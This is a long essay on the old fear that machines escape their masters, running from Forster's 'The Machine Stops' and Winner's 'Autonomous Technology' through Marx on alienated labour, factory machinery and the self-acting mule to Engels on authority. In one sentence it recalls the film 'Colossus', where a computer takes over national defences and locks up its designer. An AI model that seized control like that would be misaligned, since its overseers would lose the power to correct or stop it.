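# The fear of machines escaping human control, from Marx's alienated labour to technology with a logic of its own

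## What it means to say that a machine has escaped its master

The idea that machines can escape human control, and act against their makers or without regard to them, has appeared in literature and political thought for about two hundred years. Novelists, philosophers, economists and physicists have held different versions of it. Karl Marx argued in the 1840s that the things workers made stood over them as an alien power because they belonged to someone else. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, writing in the 1950s, thought that technical method had taken its own course and no longer needed a master.

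*The Machine Stops*, a short story by the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909), gives an early picture of such a loss of control. People live underground, each alone in a small six-sided room, where buttons bring food, clothing, music, baths and the faces of friends on a glowing plate. A single world-wide apparatus, the Machine, supplies all of this, and a Central Committee publishes the book that tells people which button to press. A young man named Kuno finds an old ventilation shaft and climbs to the surface without a permit, but the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, drags him back down. He tells his mother that people built the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now".

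Very little in the plot requires the Machine to be alive, though Kuno talks as if it were. The Mending Apparatus that seizes him has come to close a leak, and it hauls down brushwood and bundles of fern along with him. Forster's narrator gives a drier explanation. The people who had understood the whole Machine left full directions when they died, and each of their successors mastered a portion. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he knew of his neighbour's, until nobody in the world "understood the monster as a whole". The Committee announced each new development, but only in response to a pressure whose source no one could name. Then the music acquires a gasping sound and the bath water stinks, and people complain for a while and get used to it. The Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. At last the communication system breaks down, light and air fail after it, and the population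 dies in the tunnels.

### Winner's definition, and the three assumptions behind mastery

*Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, is the most careful survey of these ideas. Winner uses "autonomous technology" for every view on which technology has escaped human control and follows its own course. Forster's story is one of his main examples. It first appeared in a periodical in November 1909, and a 1928 collection reprinted it, but Winner dates it to the late 1920s and praises Forster for resisting that decade's taste for clockwork futures.

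The word "technology" once had a narrower meaning. Winner points out that Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts, and in 1961 as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with material goods. He thought even the later definition was narrower than common usage, and he divided technology into apparatus (tools, machines, weapons, appliances), technique (skills, methods and routines), organization (factories, armies, bureaucracies) and networks, which join people and apparatus across great distances. A machine is one kind of apparatus, a device whose powered parts carry out an operation that a person would otherwise do by hand. Someone who complains that technology is out of control may mean a machine or an office and its rules.

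"Autonomous" comes from moral philosophy. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows a law it gives itself, and heteronomous when its law comes from outside. A tool should be the clearest case of heteronomy, because its user's will governs it. Calling technology autonomous therefore means that human will no longer governs it, but does not imply that technology has a will of its own. Winner's definition combines being out of human control with being self-governing, but a cart running away downhill is only the first, because the slope determines where it goes. So a writer who shows that people have lost control of a technical system must still explain what now determines its direction before calling it autonomous.

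Winner argues that the idea of a machine escaping its master is disturbing, and even surprising, because it contradicts three assumptions that the Western tradition had treated as too obvious to defend. The first is that people know best what they have made, the second is that what they make stays under their firm control, and the third is that technology is neutral, a means whose benefit or harm depends on its use.

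He challenges the assumption about knowledge with an observation borrowed from the social critic Paul Goodman that most people are helpless when something needs repair. When a complicated mechanism breaks down, its owner has to send for somebody who understands it. The example is fair, but it proves less than it seems to, because the repairer does understand the mechanism. No single person any longer understands the whole, and whether that is a loss depends on whether "people" in the assumption means each person or all of them together. The successors in Forster's story have a complete set of directions between them, but it doesn't help them because no one is in a position to put the portions together.

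Winner lists freeways, power grids and weapons systems that appear to expand by some momentum of their own, so that talk of using them in a controlled way begins to sound absurd. No driver chose the extent of the freeway network, for example, and it keeps growing. But such systems may only appear to have their own momentum. The freeway example shows that a system can grow without anyone planning the whole, but it doesn't show that no one could stop it.

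On neutrality, he asks who would call the technologies of the industrial age neutral with regard to the highest ideals of medieval society. Factories did more than serve the purposes people already had. They favoured some ways of living and made others hard to keep up, whatever they produced. This seems right, but the failure of neutrality has the least to do with autonomy. A machine can strongly favour one side and still be fully under control, as when an owner installs it because it favours him.

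Some of the three assumptions can therefore fail while others hold. Winner does not conclude from their problems that technology really has broken loose. He calls that notion bizarre on its surface and says he is looking for the rational core of positions that are sometimes less than rational.

### Why the language is that of master and slave

Writers on this subject nearly always speak of masters and servants, a habit much older than the fear itself. In *Politics*, written about 350 BC, Aristotle divided the instruments a man uses into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man a living one. In a household, the slave is a living possession, an instrument that takes precedence over the rest. Aristotle then imagined every tool doing its own work, like the moving statues that legend attributed to Daedalus. If the shuttle wove and the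 plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves.

Aristotle's remark comes from a definition of property, not a forecast of automation, and he went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. But he treats the slave and the self-working tool as substitutes for each other. Winner finds the same substitution in modern hopes that automatic industry will free mankind from toil, since in both cases something must serve so that somebody can be free. He adds that politics has other ways of describing power, such as membership, participation and consent, but that hardly any of them have entered talk about technology, which was left with the image of one-way command.

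Aristotle imagined tools that work by themselves, but he required them to be "obeying or anticipating the will of others". With an ordinary tool, the hand that moves it also directs it, and a shuttle does nothing unless someone throws it. Once a tool moves by itself, obedience becomes a separate requirement that it can fail to meet.

The master's position also had a weakness from the start. Aristotle observed that the master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to execute. Mastery therefore never required the knowledge that Winner's first assumption ascribes to it, but it made the master dependent on someone who had that knowledge. In the early nineteenth century the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued from this dependence that the master, who wanted to be independent, finds that he relies on the slave for his whole way of life, while the slave gains a sense of himself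 by working on the world. Winner thinks that modern anxieties about technology resemble Hegel's ambiguous bondage more closely than they resemble an uprising, although the uprising is better known. English took the word "robot" from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which artificial workers revolt, and the Czech *robota* means compulsory labour.

The comparison with an escaped slave fails in one important way. A slave is a person, with purposes that the master has suppressed, and by escaping gains the freedom that the master loses. When a loom runs out of control, its owner may lose freedom without anyone gaining it.

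### Three claims under one label

"The machine has escaped its master" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The class claim is that workers have lost control of machines to the people who own them. This is Marx's view, and it involves his notion of capital, which is money, and the machines and materials it buys, used to make more money by employing people for wages. A loom on which a family weaves its own blankets is not capital, but it becomes capital when a mill owner hires someone to run it and sells the cloth at a profit. Winner reads Marx as saying that mastery over technology has passed to a small part of society rather than vanished, and that a human being stands behind the apparently living machine and profits from it.

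The system claim is that nobody, including the owners, directs the technical or economic system as a whole. Winner attributes it to Ellul and to the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, for whom the ruling class does not steer the mechanism but merely has "a comfortable seat for the ride".

The device claim is that a particular machine acts against its maker's purpose. This claim is the usual one in popular films. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which Winner describes with some amusement, a giant computer takes over the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union and has its designer locked up.

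Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false, as the example of a power loom shows. Suppose the loom stands in a mill whose owner has no competitors. He sets its speed, decides what it weaves and keeps the proceeds, and the weaver who tends it must keep pace or leave. The class claim is therefore true. The other two are false, because the owner is directing the loom and could halve its speed tomorrow, and the loom does exactly what its designer meant it to do.

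Suppose the weavers buy the mill, run it by vote, and sell their cloth in competition with a hundred other weaver-owned mills. Whenever one mill speeds up its looms, the price of cloth falls, and a mill that doesn't follow can't pay for its yarn. The looms run faster even if every weaver in the trade would prefer them slower. Here the system claim is true. The workers are the owners, so no owner has taken control away from them, and the looms work properly.

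The same weavers might instead have one customer, who takes a fixed quantity at an agreed price, leaving them free to run the mill as they please. To keep output steady, they fit the loom with a regulator that speeds it up whenever the yards per hour fall. Then a delivery of weak yarn arrives. Threads break, output drops, the regulator speeds up the loom, and more threads break. The regulator is working as designed, but it defeats its maker's purpose of keeping output steady. This is a modest form of the device claim, in which the loom has nothing like a wish.

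Real cases will often combine features of the three mills. A weaver exhausted by the speed of the loom could be working in any of them, and she couldn't tell which from her exhaustion alone. But the remedies differ. A change of owner would help in the first mill. It has already failed in the second, where only an agreement among all the mills would slow the looms. In the third, the weavers need a better regulator or someone ready to switch the looms off.

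### Four questions

To find out which claim a writer is making, and whether the argument supports it, one has to ask:

1. Who has lost control?
2. What, if anything, has gained it?
3. What drives the process?
4. What would restore control?

The second question includes the words "if anything" because, unlike control over a slave, control over a machine can lapse without passing to anybody. The third matters most for judging an argument, since a writer who cannot name the process has reported an impression without explaining anything. An answer to the fourth helps check the other three, because if the proposed cure would not affect the alleged cause, one of the two is probably wrong.

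In Forster's story everyone has lost control, the Central Committee as much as the people in their rooms. Kuno would say that the Machine has gained it, but the narrator speaks only of a pressure. When beds fail to appear one night all over the world, the crowds blame someone who must be "trying to make himself king", but the story contains no such person. They are assuming something close to the class claim, though the system claim is true of their world. The desire for comfort drives the process, together with a division of knowledge so fine that no one understands the whole. Forster is bleak about whether control can be regained. Kuno admits that he has no remedy except to tell people, again and again, that he has seen the hills above ground. Control of a sort returns only when the Machine collapses and kills those who depend on it, and Kuno and his mother die disagreeing about whether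 even that will last. She expects some fool to start the Machine again tomorrow, but he is certain that humanity has learnt its lesson.

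## How a product comes to rule its maker: Marx on alienated labour

The class claim raises the question of how a thing can have power over the person who made it. Marx answered it in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* with an analysis of wage labour. He called such labour alienated, or estranged, because what the worker makes confronts him as an independent and hostile power. Marx was twenty-six, living in Paris, and had only begun to study the economists. He mentioned machines only in passing, but he meant the argument to hold for everything that wage workers make, whether a coat, a palace or a machine.

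### What Marx took from Feuerbach and Hegel

Marx took the pattern of his argument from the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach's theory of religion. In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), Feuerbach held that God is human nature seen as though it were another being. People take qualities they value in themselves, such as wisdom, love and justice, remove the limits these have in any one person, and attribute them to a God. They then think of themselves as objects that this God judges and commands. Feuerbach thought the transfer diminished people: "In order to enrich God, man must become poor". He argued that monks who renounced earthly love found it again in the Virgin Mary, and that the more strictly they renounced it, the more she meant to them.

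It is not clear that crediting God with a quality always leaves people with less of it. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports a 1987 study by Schoenfeld, who found that people who credit God with a good quality do not automatically think worse of human beings. A believer can call God wise and still see some wisdom in himself. In this respect the theory fits mill work better than it fits religion, because the weaver does not have the cloth that the mill owner sells.

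Marx took from Hegel the idea that human beings make themselves what they are through work. He called this the outstanding achievement of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), but complained that Hegel recognised only mental work. In Hegel's account, as Marx read it, the mind produces a world of objects that seems foreign to it until it recognises them as its own thought. Marx objected that this recognition leaves the objects themselves unchanged. A believer may stop worshipping God after realising that God is his own nature, but a weaver who realises that her work paid for the mill must still work there. Marx wrote that the idea of communism is enough to abolish the idea of private property, but that abolishing actual private property takes action.

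### What the wage worker loses

Marx started from what he called an economic fact, that the worker becomes poorer the more wealth he produces. A small calculation shows under what conditions this would be true.

Marx began his notes on wages by observing that the capitalist can live longer without the worker than the worker can without him. Suppose a weaver with no savings earns 12 shillings a week, just what she needs to live on. Once the owner has paid for yarn and coal, her cloth brings in 20 shillings a week. He keeps 8, lives on 4 and saves 4, so after fifty weeks he has 200 shillings. If they then quarrel over her wage and the loom stands idle, he can live for fifty weeks on what he has saved from her cloth, but she can't last a week.

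Suppose she works harder all year, for the same wage, and makes enough extra cloth to bring in 25 shillings a week. The owner saves 9 shillings a week instead of 4, and at the end of the year he could hold out for more than two years. She eats as well as before, but by making more she has weakened her bargaining position against him.

Suppose instead that he raises her wage to 14 shillings and she saves the extra two. After fifty weeks she could hold out for about eight weeks and he for eighty-seven. She is better off, but he can outlast her by a wider margin than before she sped up. She would have to receive three-quarters of the extra five shillings to keep the margin the same.

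So Marx's "fact" combines a claim about poverty with a claim about power, and the claim about power is stronger. Even the claim about power depends on who gets the proceeds of the extra cloth. Marx thought the worker would not get them, because workers compete for employment, and because employers combined freely while the law prohibited workers from doing the same. Where the law permits unions, his conclusion is less secure. But he did not think more money would solve the problem. He wrote that a forced rise in wages would be "nothing but better payment for the slave".

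Marx's reason was that the weaver loses control of her work before she loses the cloth. The owner decides what she weaves and for how long, so the cloth is the result of work that was already not her own. Nobody physically forces her to work, but she would go hungry otherwise, and Marx counted this as forced labour. He remarked that people shun such work like the plague once nothing compels them to do it, and that the worker feels at home only when she is not working.

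Marx's claim about the loss of something distinctively human is harder to check. He used Feuerbach's term "species-being" for the human capacity to make one's own activity an object of will. Bees and beavers build only what they or their young immediately need, while people can also build without immediate need, to the standard of any species, and with beauty in mind. Wage labour turns this capacity into a way of buying food. But a peasant who ploughs her own field also works to eat. If working from need were enough for estrangement, estrangement would be far older than wage labour, and removing the mill owner would not end it. Marx therefore has to rely on the further point that the peasant arranges her own day and keeps the harvest.

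Marx derived estrangement from other people in a few lines. Each person comes to see others by the standard of his own position as a worker, so a weaver may see the woman at the next loom mainly as someone who could take her place. This step matters for what follows because it turns a relation between a worker and a thing into a relation between a worker and other people.

### Whether every product must become hostile

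All production puts human work into a thing. Marx called this objectification, and it would happen in any society. A woman who weaves a blanket for her own bed has objectified her work, and the blanket keeps her warm. On his account, objectification becomes alienation only "under these economic conditions", when the thing passes to someone who can use it against her.

This distinction matters for machines because every machine is past work embodied in an object. If objectification itself caused the trouble, any machine would confront people as a hostile power no matter who owned it, and the only cure would be to make fewer machines. But if the trouble lies in the relations under which people make and use machines, a loom that harms workers under one set of relations could be harmless under another.

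Marx charged Hegel with treating all objectivity as estrangement. Marcello Musto's history of the concept of alienation, in *Alienation Redux*, shows that later writers returned to that position surprisingly often. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács conceded in 1967 that his early book had equated objectivity with estrangement. Marcuse argued in 1933 that anyone who works, whether at a machine or over a technical drawing, lets the thing direct him and obeys its laws, and that no change in society could remove this. In Musto's view, Marcuse's criticism of alienation therefore became a criticism of technology and labour in general.

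Marcuse had a point, since a weaver must respect the strength of the thread whoever owns the loom. But she is not subject to the thread in the way she is subject to her employer, who can cut her wages or send her home. Marx's distinction therefore still holds, though it does not settle how much of a particular machine's harshness comes from who owns it and how much from how it is built. Finding out would require comparing the same machine under different owners, which Marx did not do in 1844.

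### The argument that the alien power is another man

Having described the product as an alien power, Marx asked whose power it was. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. The worker's product confronts him as an alien power and does not belong to him.
2. It must therefore belong to some other being.
3. That being is a god, or nature, or another human being.
4. It is neither a god nor nature.
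5. It is therefore another human being.

To support the fourth step, Marx observed that the temple builders of ancient Egypt, India and Mexico seemed to work for the gods, but that the gods "on their own were never the lords of labor". He argued that nature was not labour's master either, because it would be absurd for people to give up enjoying their products to please nature just when industry was bringing it under their control.

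Gods and nature are easy to dismiss as owners of the product. The weakness is in the word "belong", because people can own a thing and still be subject to its power. In the trade of weaver-owned mills, the cloth belongs to its makers, but its falling price gives it an alien power over them. There is no other owner in this case, and the list in the third step omits the market.

Marx also argued that if the worker's activity is a torment to him, it must give satisfaction and pleasure to someone else. This is false as a general principle, because a traffic jam can torment every driver in it without pleasing anyone.

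Marx had a better defence. He wrote that a person's estrangement always takes practical form in relations with other people, and that even in religion it appears as the layman's relation to the priest. One can accept this. The market, too, consists of people buying and selling, so whatever power products have over people works through what other people do. But it does not follow that any of those people are in command, and among the weaver-owners nobody is. Marx's inference therefore does not rule out an impersonal arrangement that serves nobody's will. Feuerbach's believers had submitted to a power that no one held, and Marx could apply the theory to the mill only by putting a person in God's place.

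Marx also did not hold to the conclusion consistently. He said that private property looks like the cause of alienated labour but is at first its consequence, and that the two reinforce each other only later. On that view, the owner owes his position to the way people work, and replacing him might leave that way of working intact. Marx made a similar point against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who demanded equal wages. He replied that equal wages would turn society itself into "an abstract capitalist". Alienation would continue with no particular man as master. In the third manuscript, Marx went further and wrote that an "inhuman power" holds sway over everything, including the capitalist. How he would have reconciled this with the idea of a human master is unknown, because the first manuscript breaks off soon after he turns to the non-worker's side of the relation.

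### The power that nobody holds in "The German Ideology"

In *The German Ideology* (1845–46), Marx and Friedrich Engels, by then his regular collaborator, later described the same experience with no master involved. They wrote that what people themselves produce hardens into "an objective power above us, growing out of our control, thwarting our expectations".

They traced this power to the division of labour. Each person has one occupation, such as hunting or herding, and must keep to it or lose his living. People depend on one another's work, but their cooperation arose without anyone agreeing to it or arranging it. Its combined force therefore seems to them to come from outside, and they do not know where it came from or where it is going. Its largest form is the world market, where supply and demand make the fortunes of some nations and ruin others.

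This is the system claim, because everyone has lost control and nobody in particular has gained it. The account is better than the one in the manuscripts because it describes the process by which a wholly human power can come to be under no human's direction. The search for an owner could not explain that. Marx and Engels now put "alienation" in inverted commas, as a word for philosophers. Mészáros (1970) argued that Marx was not dropping the concept, but objecting only to talk of estrangement that made no reference to social practice.

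Their remedy changed less than their diagnosis. Marx and Engels still called for the abolition of private property, now together with the communist regulation of production. They added that communism would need highly developed industry, since without it people would go back to fighting over necessities, and that the leading nations would have to act at the same time. If unplanned cooperation is the cause, a common plan is at least the right kind of remedy. But they linked planning to property too easily when they called the division of labour and private property "identical expressions". A state could take over every mill in the country and still keep each weaver at her loom for life, under orders from officials she has never met.

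### Why the argument arrived late

By the time most readers met these arguments, such a state existed. According to the notes to Progress Publishers' *Marx's Economic & Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, the work is unfinished and partly a rough draft, and the Institute of Marxism-Leninism in Moscow first published it in German in 1932. An English translation followed in 1959. *The German Ideology* also appeared in 1932, according to Links' *Alienation in Karl Marx's early writing*. Lucio Colletti pointed out in an introduction carried by MR Online (2020) that the first generation of Marxists had approached Marx through *Capital* and his other published writings, and could not fully understand the philosophy behind them.

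Marcuse (1932), reviewing the manuscripts as soon as they appeared, thought they might require a new interpretation of Marx's later economics. Readers from the 1930s onward also knew of assembly lines and of a Soviet government that had expropriated the factory owners and kept the factories, neither of which Marx had seen. Soviet authorities had little wish to discuss alienation, and Musto quotes the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre as saying that the concept had to disappear there by order from above. The critic Lucien Goldmann expected economic planning to end alienation itself. By 1955, Marcuse did not expect common ownership to end it, because people would still be working for an apparatus they did not control.

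The Soviet case does not refute Marx's inference to a human master, because the inference requires only that the product belong to "some other man than the worker". A defender can say that officials had taken the mill owner's place, which is a good answer if the officials really decided what the factories made and how fast. But if they were meeting targets that none of them could change, expropriating the owners had removed one master without giving anybody control.

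## How factory machinery came to direct the worker

Marx devoted a long chapter of *Capital Volume One* (1867) to machinery, drawing on spindle speeds, strike reports and factory inspectors' letters. Like the wage worker in his 1844 manuscripts, the factory worker in this chapter makes what an owner tells her to make, but she must also keep up with an engine. The chapter explains in detail how control over the pace of work passed from the worker to the machinery, but it is less clear about how much of the resulting harm comes from the machinery itself.

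### From a spinner's fingers to an automatic mill

Marx wrote that fully developed machinery has three parts: a motor, such as a water wheel or steam engine, that produces the motion; shafts and gears that transmit it; and a working machine that applies tools to the material. He argued that the industrial revolution began with the working machine rather than the engine. When John Wyatt brought out his spinning machine in 1735, he described it as a machine "to spin without fingers" and didn't mention the donkey that was to drive it. Steam engines had existed since the late seventeenth century, but they changed industry little until there were machines that needed more power than people or animals could supply.

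The working machine mattered because it held the tools itself, so the worker's limbs no longer limited their number. In Germany someone tried to make one spinner work two wheels at once, using both hands and both feet, but this proved too difficult. The spinning jenny turned twelve to eighteen spindles from the start. The worker still had to supply power, watch the machine and correct its mistakes, but an engine could provide the power instead.

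Owners could then drive a whole room of machines from one engine and arrange them in sequence so that each supplied the next. If a carding machine prepares 40 pounds of cotton an hour and each spinning machine uses 10, the mill needs four spinning machines for every carding machine. An owner who speeds up the carding must also speed up the spinning, or cotton will pile up. Marx called such a system, when driven by an engine, a huge automaton, meaning a mechanism that moves by itself and needs only attendants.

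Machinery also changed how people designed work. In the older workshops, where employers divided a craft among hand workers, each step had to be something a person could do. The designer of a machine system could break the process into steps without considering what a person could do by hand, and then employ people wherever the machines still required them.

### What it means for a machine to use a worker

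Marx wrote that the craftsman makes use of a tool, but that in the factory "the machine makes use of him". The phrase is figurative, since a loom has no purposes. It combines an economic reversal with a technical one.

The economic reversal occurs wherever an owner hires people to make his equipment and materials yield a profit. A hand-weaver working at her employer's loom is already in this position. The technical reversal occurs when the worker has to follow the machine's movements. A hand-weaver throws the shuttle herself, but at a power-loom she has to move when a thread breaks. Marx said that all capitalist production involves the economic reversal, and that the factory gives it "technical and palpable reality". If the weaver bought the power-loom, the economic reversal would disappear, but the technical one would remain because she would still have to be there when a thread broke.

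Marx also described the machine as dead labour that dominates living labour and "pumps dry" the worker's strength. Dead labour is past work that now exists as a machine or a material. A power-loom contains the work of miners, founders and fitters, and living labour is the work of the weaver who tends it. The loom performs movements that once required the weaver's skill, so its owner can replace her more easily, which gives him power over her.

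Marx quoted a statement from employers that an operative's skill could be taught in six months. If a mill owner with enough savings to live for fifty weeks without selling cloth quarrels with his weavers, he can train new ones in twenty-six weeks and still have money left. If the trade took seven years to learn, his money would run out long before anyone was ready. Employers had a reason to belittle their workers' skill, but even if training took nine months, the owner could replace his weavers before his savings ran out.

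Machinery also allowed owners to demand more work in each hour. According to figures Lord Ashley gave the House of Commons in 1844, which Marx cited, power-looms went from 60 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute in 1819 to 140 in 1842. A worker following a pair of spinning mules walked 8 miles in a twelve-hour day in 1815 and 20 miles in 1832.

Mill owners, rather than the steam engine, set the speed of the machines. The factory inspector Leonard Horner explained that an owner looks for the fastest pace that the machinery, the quality of the product and the workers can stand, and often has to slow down because going too fast causes breakages. The hours could also vary. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the working day in his two Preston mills from twelve hours to eleven, and after about a year he was getting the same output at the same cost. Average weekly wages in his weaving department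 rose slightly, from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d. After Parliament imposed a ten-hour day in 1847, owners ran their machines faster. The speed of mule spindles rose from 5,000 turns a minute in 1839 to 6,000 in 1862. Marx presented these facts as evidence that employers turn every improvement into harder work, but they also show that steam-driven mills could run for different hours and at different speeds.

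### Ure's two descriptions of the factory

Marx took much of his picture of the automatic factory from Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor who admired it and spoke for the mill owners in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). Ure defined the factory in two ways. In the first definition, workers of many kinds tend "with assiduous skill" a system of machines that a central power keeps in motion. In the second, the factory is "a vast automaton" with mechanical organs and intellectual organs (the workers), all subordinate to a force that regulates itself. Ure considered the second definition the "strictest sense" of the word "factory", according to an extract from the book published by History of Information.

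Marx pointed out that these descriptions differ greatly, because the workers are in charge in one and the automaton in the other. He thought that the description with the workers in charge could fit any large-scale use of machinery, but that the one with the automaton in charge was characteristic of machinery's use by capital.

Marx argued that factory owners had no technical reason to keep a worker at one machine for life. Because the engine drove the looms, workers could change places without interrupting production. Manufacturers showed this between 1848 and 1850, when they used relays of workers to keep the machines going. Owners still kept people at one machine, he argued, because someone who had served it since childhood was cheap to employ and could not easily leave.

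Marx's case is weaker on the pace of work. He wrote that anyone who works at a machine should learn from childhood to adapt to its "uniform and unceasing motion", and he didn't say that a change of owner would alter this.

Even so, the chapter keeps the human master of 1844. Marx wrote that the science, natural forces and past labour in the factory make up the power of the "master", an ordinary English word for an employer. This master writes the rule book and deducts fines from wages. Ure, who supported the manufacturers, had instead described steam as a kindly power that summons "his myriads of willing menials". His description put a machine in charge and left out the manufacturer, an omission that suited the manufacturers.

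### The spinning mule as a weapon against strikers

If owners installed machines to defeat their workers, the class claim applies to the invention of machines as well as their use. Both sides' favourite example was the self-acting mule. A mule is a spinning machine with a moving carriage, which draws out and twists the threads as it rolls forward and winds them onto spindles as it returns. On the older hand mule, a spinner pushed the carriage back and guided the winding. This took strength and long practice, and when the spinners stopped work, the mill stopped too.

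Parliament legalised unions in 1824. Factory owners facing a spinners' strike then hired the inventor Richard Roberts to build a mule that made these movements by itself, and he patented it in 1825, as Aurich and Dittmar (2023) recount in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*. Ure was delighted, and wrote that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Marx quoted the remark with disgust but accepted the claim behind it. He added that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 for the sole purpose of arming capital against workers' revolts. He also quoted James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam-hammer, who had introduced self-acting tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth said he had cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits.

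To test whether conflict affected invention in general, and not only in a few cases, Aurich and Dittmar counted reports of strikes in *The Times* from 1790 to 1850 and compared them with patents in the same industry and year. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 per cent more patents across all industries and 2.3 per cent more in textiles. After 1824, each further report in textiles was associated with an additional 7.6 per cent. The relationship remained when they allowed for wages and output. Textile patents also shifted towards jobs in which workers had not been organised, and the relative pay of less skilled workers rose.

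These results support Marx's view that strikes encouraged invention, but not his suggestion that machines were invented solely as weapons against workers' revolts. The work is a preliminary draft, newspaper reports are only a rough measure of strikes, and years may pass before anyone installs a patented machine. Aurich and Dittmar found a stronger relationship with strikes for good textile patents than for the rest, but none for the top 5 per cent. Strikes may therefore have prompted many useful improvements, but not the most important inventions.

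The economist William Lazonick argued in a 1979 article that skilled spinners in Britain largely kept their position after the self-acting mule was introduced. The man in charge of the new mules, the minder, still headed a small team of assistants, called piecers, who joined broken threads. Employers found him useful because he supervised the piecers and kept them working, and strong unions defended his place and his pay. Marx had repeated the prediction that self-acting mules would lead mills to discharge most of the men and keep adolescents and children. But he also noted that, some forty years after the patent, mills spinning fine yarn still needed a worker's help with the carriage.

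The self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, did some harm to spinners, since wages on the older hand mule fell after its invention. But Marx relied for his account of what the machine would do on Andrew Ure, who was promoting the factory system. An owner who buys a machine to get rid of skilled men may find that he still needs them.

The mule also counts against a common reading of Marx, in which each machine brings its own form of society. That reading fits his remark in the 1840s that "the handmill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. But MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, argues that the detailed discussion in *Capital* shows social relations shaping the machinery. He adds that the aphorism is also historically wrong, because feudal lords seem to have tried to suppress hand mills in favour of water mills, which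 made it easier to exact dues. One of Marx's own examples also supports MacKenzie's reading. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English did not use it because their stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs.

### Opposing the use of machines rather than the machines

People had attacked machinery long before the steam-powered mill. Marx repeated a story that the mayor of Danzig, fearing unemployment, had the inventor of a ribbon-loom secretly strangled or drowned. Hamburg's senate had the same kind of loom burnt in public. In early nineteenth-century England, workers known as Luddites destroyed machines, which gave the government an excuse for harsh measures. Marx thought that workers needed "both time and experience" to distinguish machinery from its use by capital and to attack how owners used it.

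Marx held that machinery in itself shortens hours and lightens work, but that it lengthens hours and makes work more intense when capitalists use it. Some economists replied that anyone who attacked the capitalist use of machinery must oppose all machinery. Marx compared these economists to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, pleading that the knife was to blame for a cut throat and that abolishing knives would return humanity to barbarism.

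The joke works because a knife is equally suited to surgery and murder, but the comparison fits badly with Marx's account of the self-acting mule. If an engineer designs a machine to make skilled workers replaceable, it will still make them replaceable after they take over the mill, so they may need a different machine as well as a different owner. Marx never fully reconciled his view that owners shape machinery for their own ends with his advice to leave the machinery alone.

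*Machinery and Modern Industry*, a University of Texas at Austin commentary on the chapter, compares the use of washing machines in two settings. In a commercial laundry, the machine lets the owner do without paid workers. At home nobody can dismiss the person who does the washing, and housewives fought to have household money spent on a machine because it saved them so much effort. This supports Marx's distinction. But the commentary adds that advertising raised standards of cleanliness, so people washed more often, and even without an employer the total amount of housework may not have fallen in many families.

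### Knowledge as a foreign power in the "Fragment on Machines"

Marx had expected more from machinery in his notebooks of 1857–58, published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*. In a few pages now famous as the "Fragment on Machines", the foreign power that confronts the worker is mainly knowledge. The worker tending the machine does not know the science that went into it, and that science affects her only through the machine's movements. No single inventor produced this knowledge. Society accumulated it, and Marx called it the "general intellect".

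*Capital* suggests why knowledge that belongs to everyone can strengthen one employer. Marx observed there that a scientific law costs nothing once somebody has discovered it, but that using the laws of electricity for telegraphy takes "a costly and extensive apparatus". Similarly, a weaver could learn every principle of the power-loom from a library book and still have no loom. The owner of the apparatus therefore controls the use of knowledge that he does not own.

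The Fragment then describes how the same knowledge might free people from toil. As science contributes more to production, less human work is necessary, and people come to watch over and regulate the process. Capital reduces the labour needed to make goods but still measures wealth by labour. Marx expected this contradiction to make production for exchange collapse, after which people would have free time to develop themselves.

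Marx wrote in *Capital* that lighter work can become a kind of torture, because the machine takes away all interest without taking away the work. This is compatible with the Fragment's view of machine-watching as a liberation, since watching a machine for an hour is very different from watching it for twelve. But the Fragment does not adequately explain how the twelve hours would become one. Better machinery made shorter hours affordable, but English hours fell only because workers' agitation forced Parliament to limit them, and employers responded by speeding up the machines.

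### Engels on authority in a mill without an owner

In *On Authority* (1872), Engels argued that even workers who owned their mill would have to submit to a kind of despotism. He was answering socialists who wanted to abolish all authority, which he defined as the imposition of another's will on ours. He asked them to imagine a cotton mill after a revolution. The cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and the mill needs an engineer for the engine and mechanics for the machines. Everyone must therefore start and finish at hours fixed by "the authority of the steam". Other questions come up throughout the day, and individuals must accept the decision whether a delegate or a majority vote settles it.

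Engels concluded that the automatic machinery of a large factory was "far more tyrannical" than small capitalists had ever been. He wrote that people have subdued the forces of nature, and that nature takes revenge by subjecting those who use it to a despotism "independent of all social organisation". He argued that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean going back to the spinning wheel.

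Marx had argued in 1844 that nature could not be the master of labour, but Engels gave it that position. In Engels's view, workers who removed the mill owner would still be subject to the despotism of the engine, and could escape it completely only by giving up the engine.

By his own definition, authority requires a will, and steam has none. The will that binds a weaver in this mill is that of her fellow workers, and the engine only gives them a reason to decide together. The engine does not require a twelve-hour day, as Gardner's shorter day in Preston had shown. Nor does it require everyone to start and finish together, since the manufacturers' relays of workers had kept the machines running while people came and went.

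The railway is a better example because two trains can't safely occupy the same stretch of track at once, so somebody has to set a timetable and the drivers have to keep to it. But Engels accepted that a committee carrying out majority decisions could set the timetable. He also used the example of a ship in danger, where everyone's life depends on immediate obedience to one person, but mills are rarely in that position.

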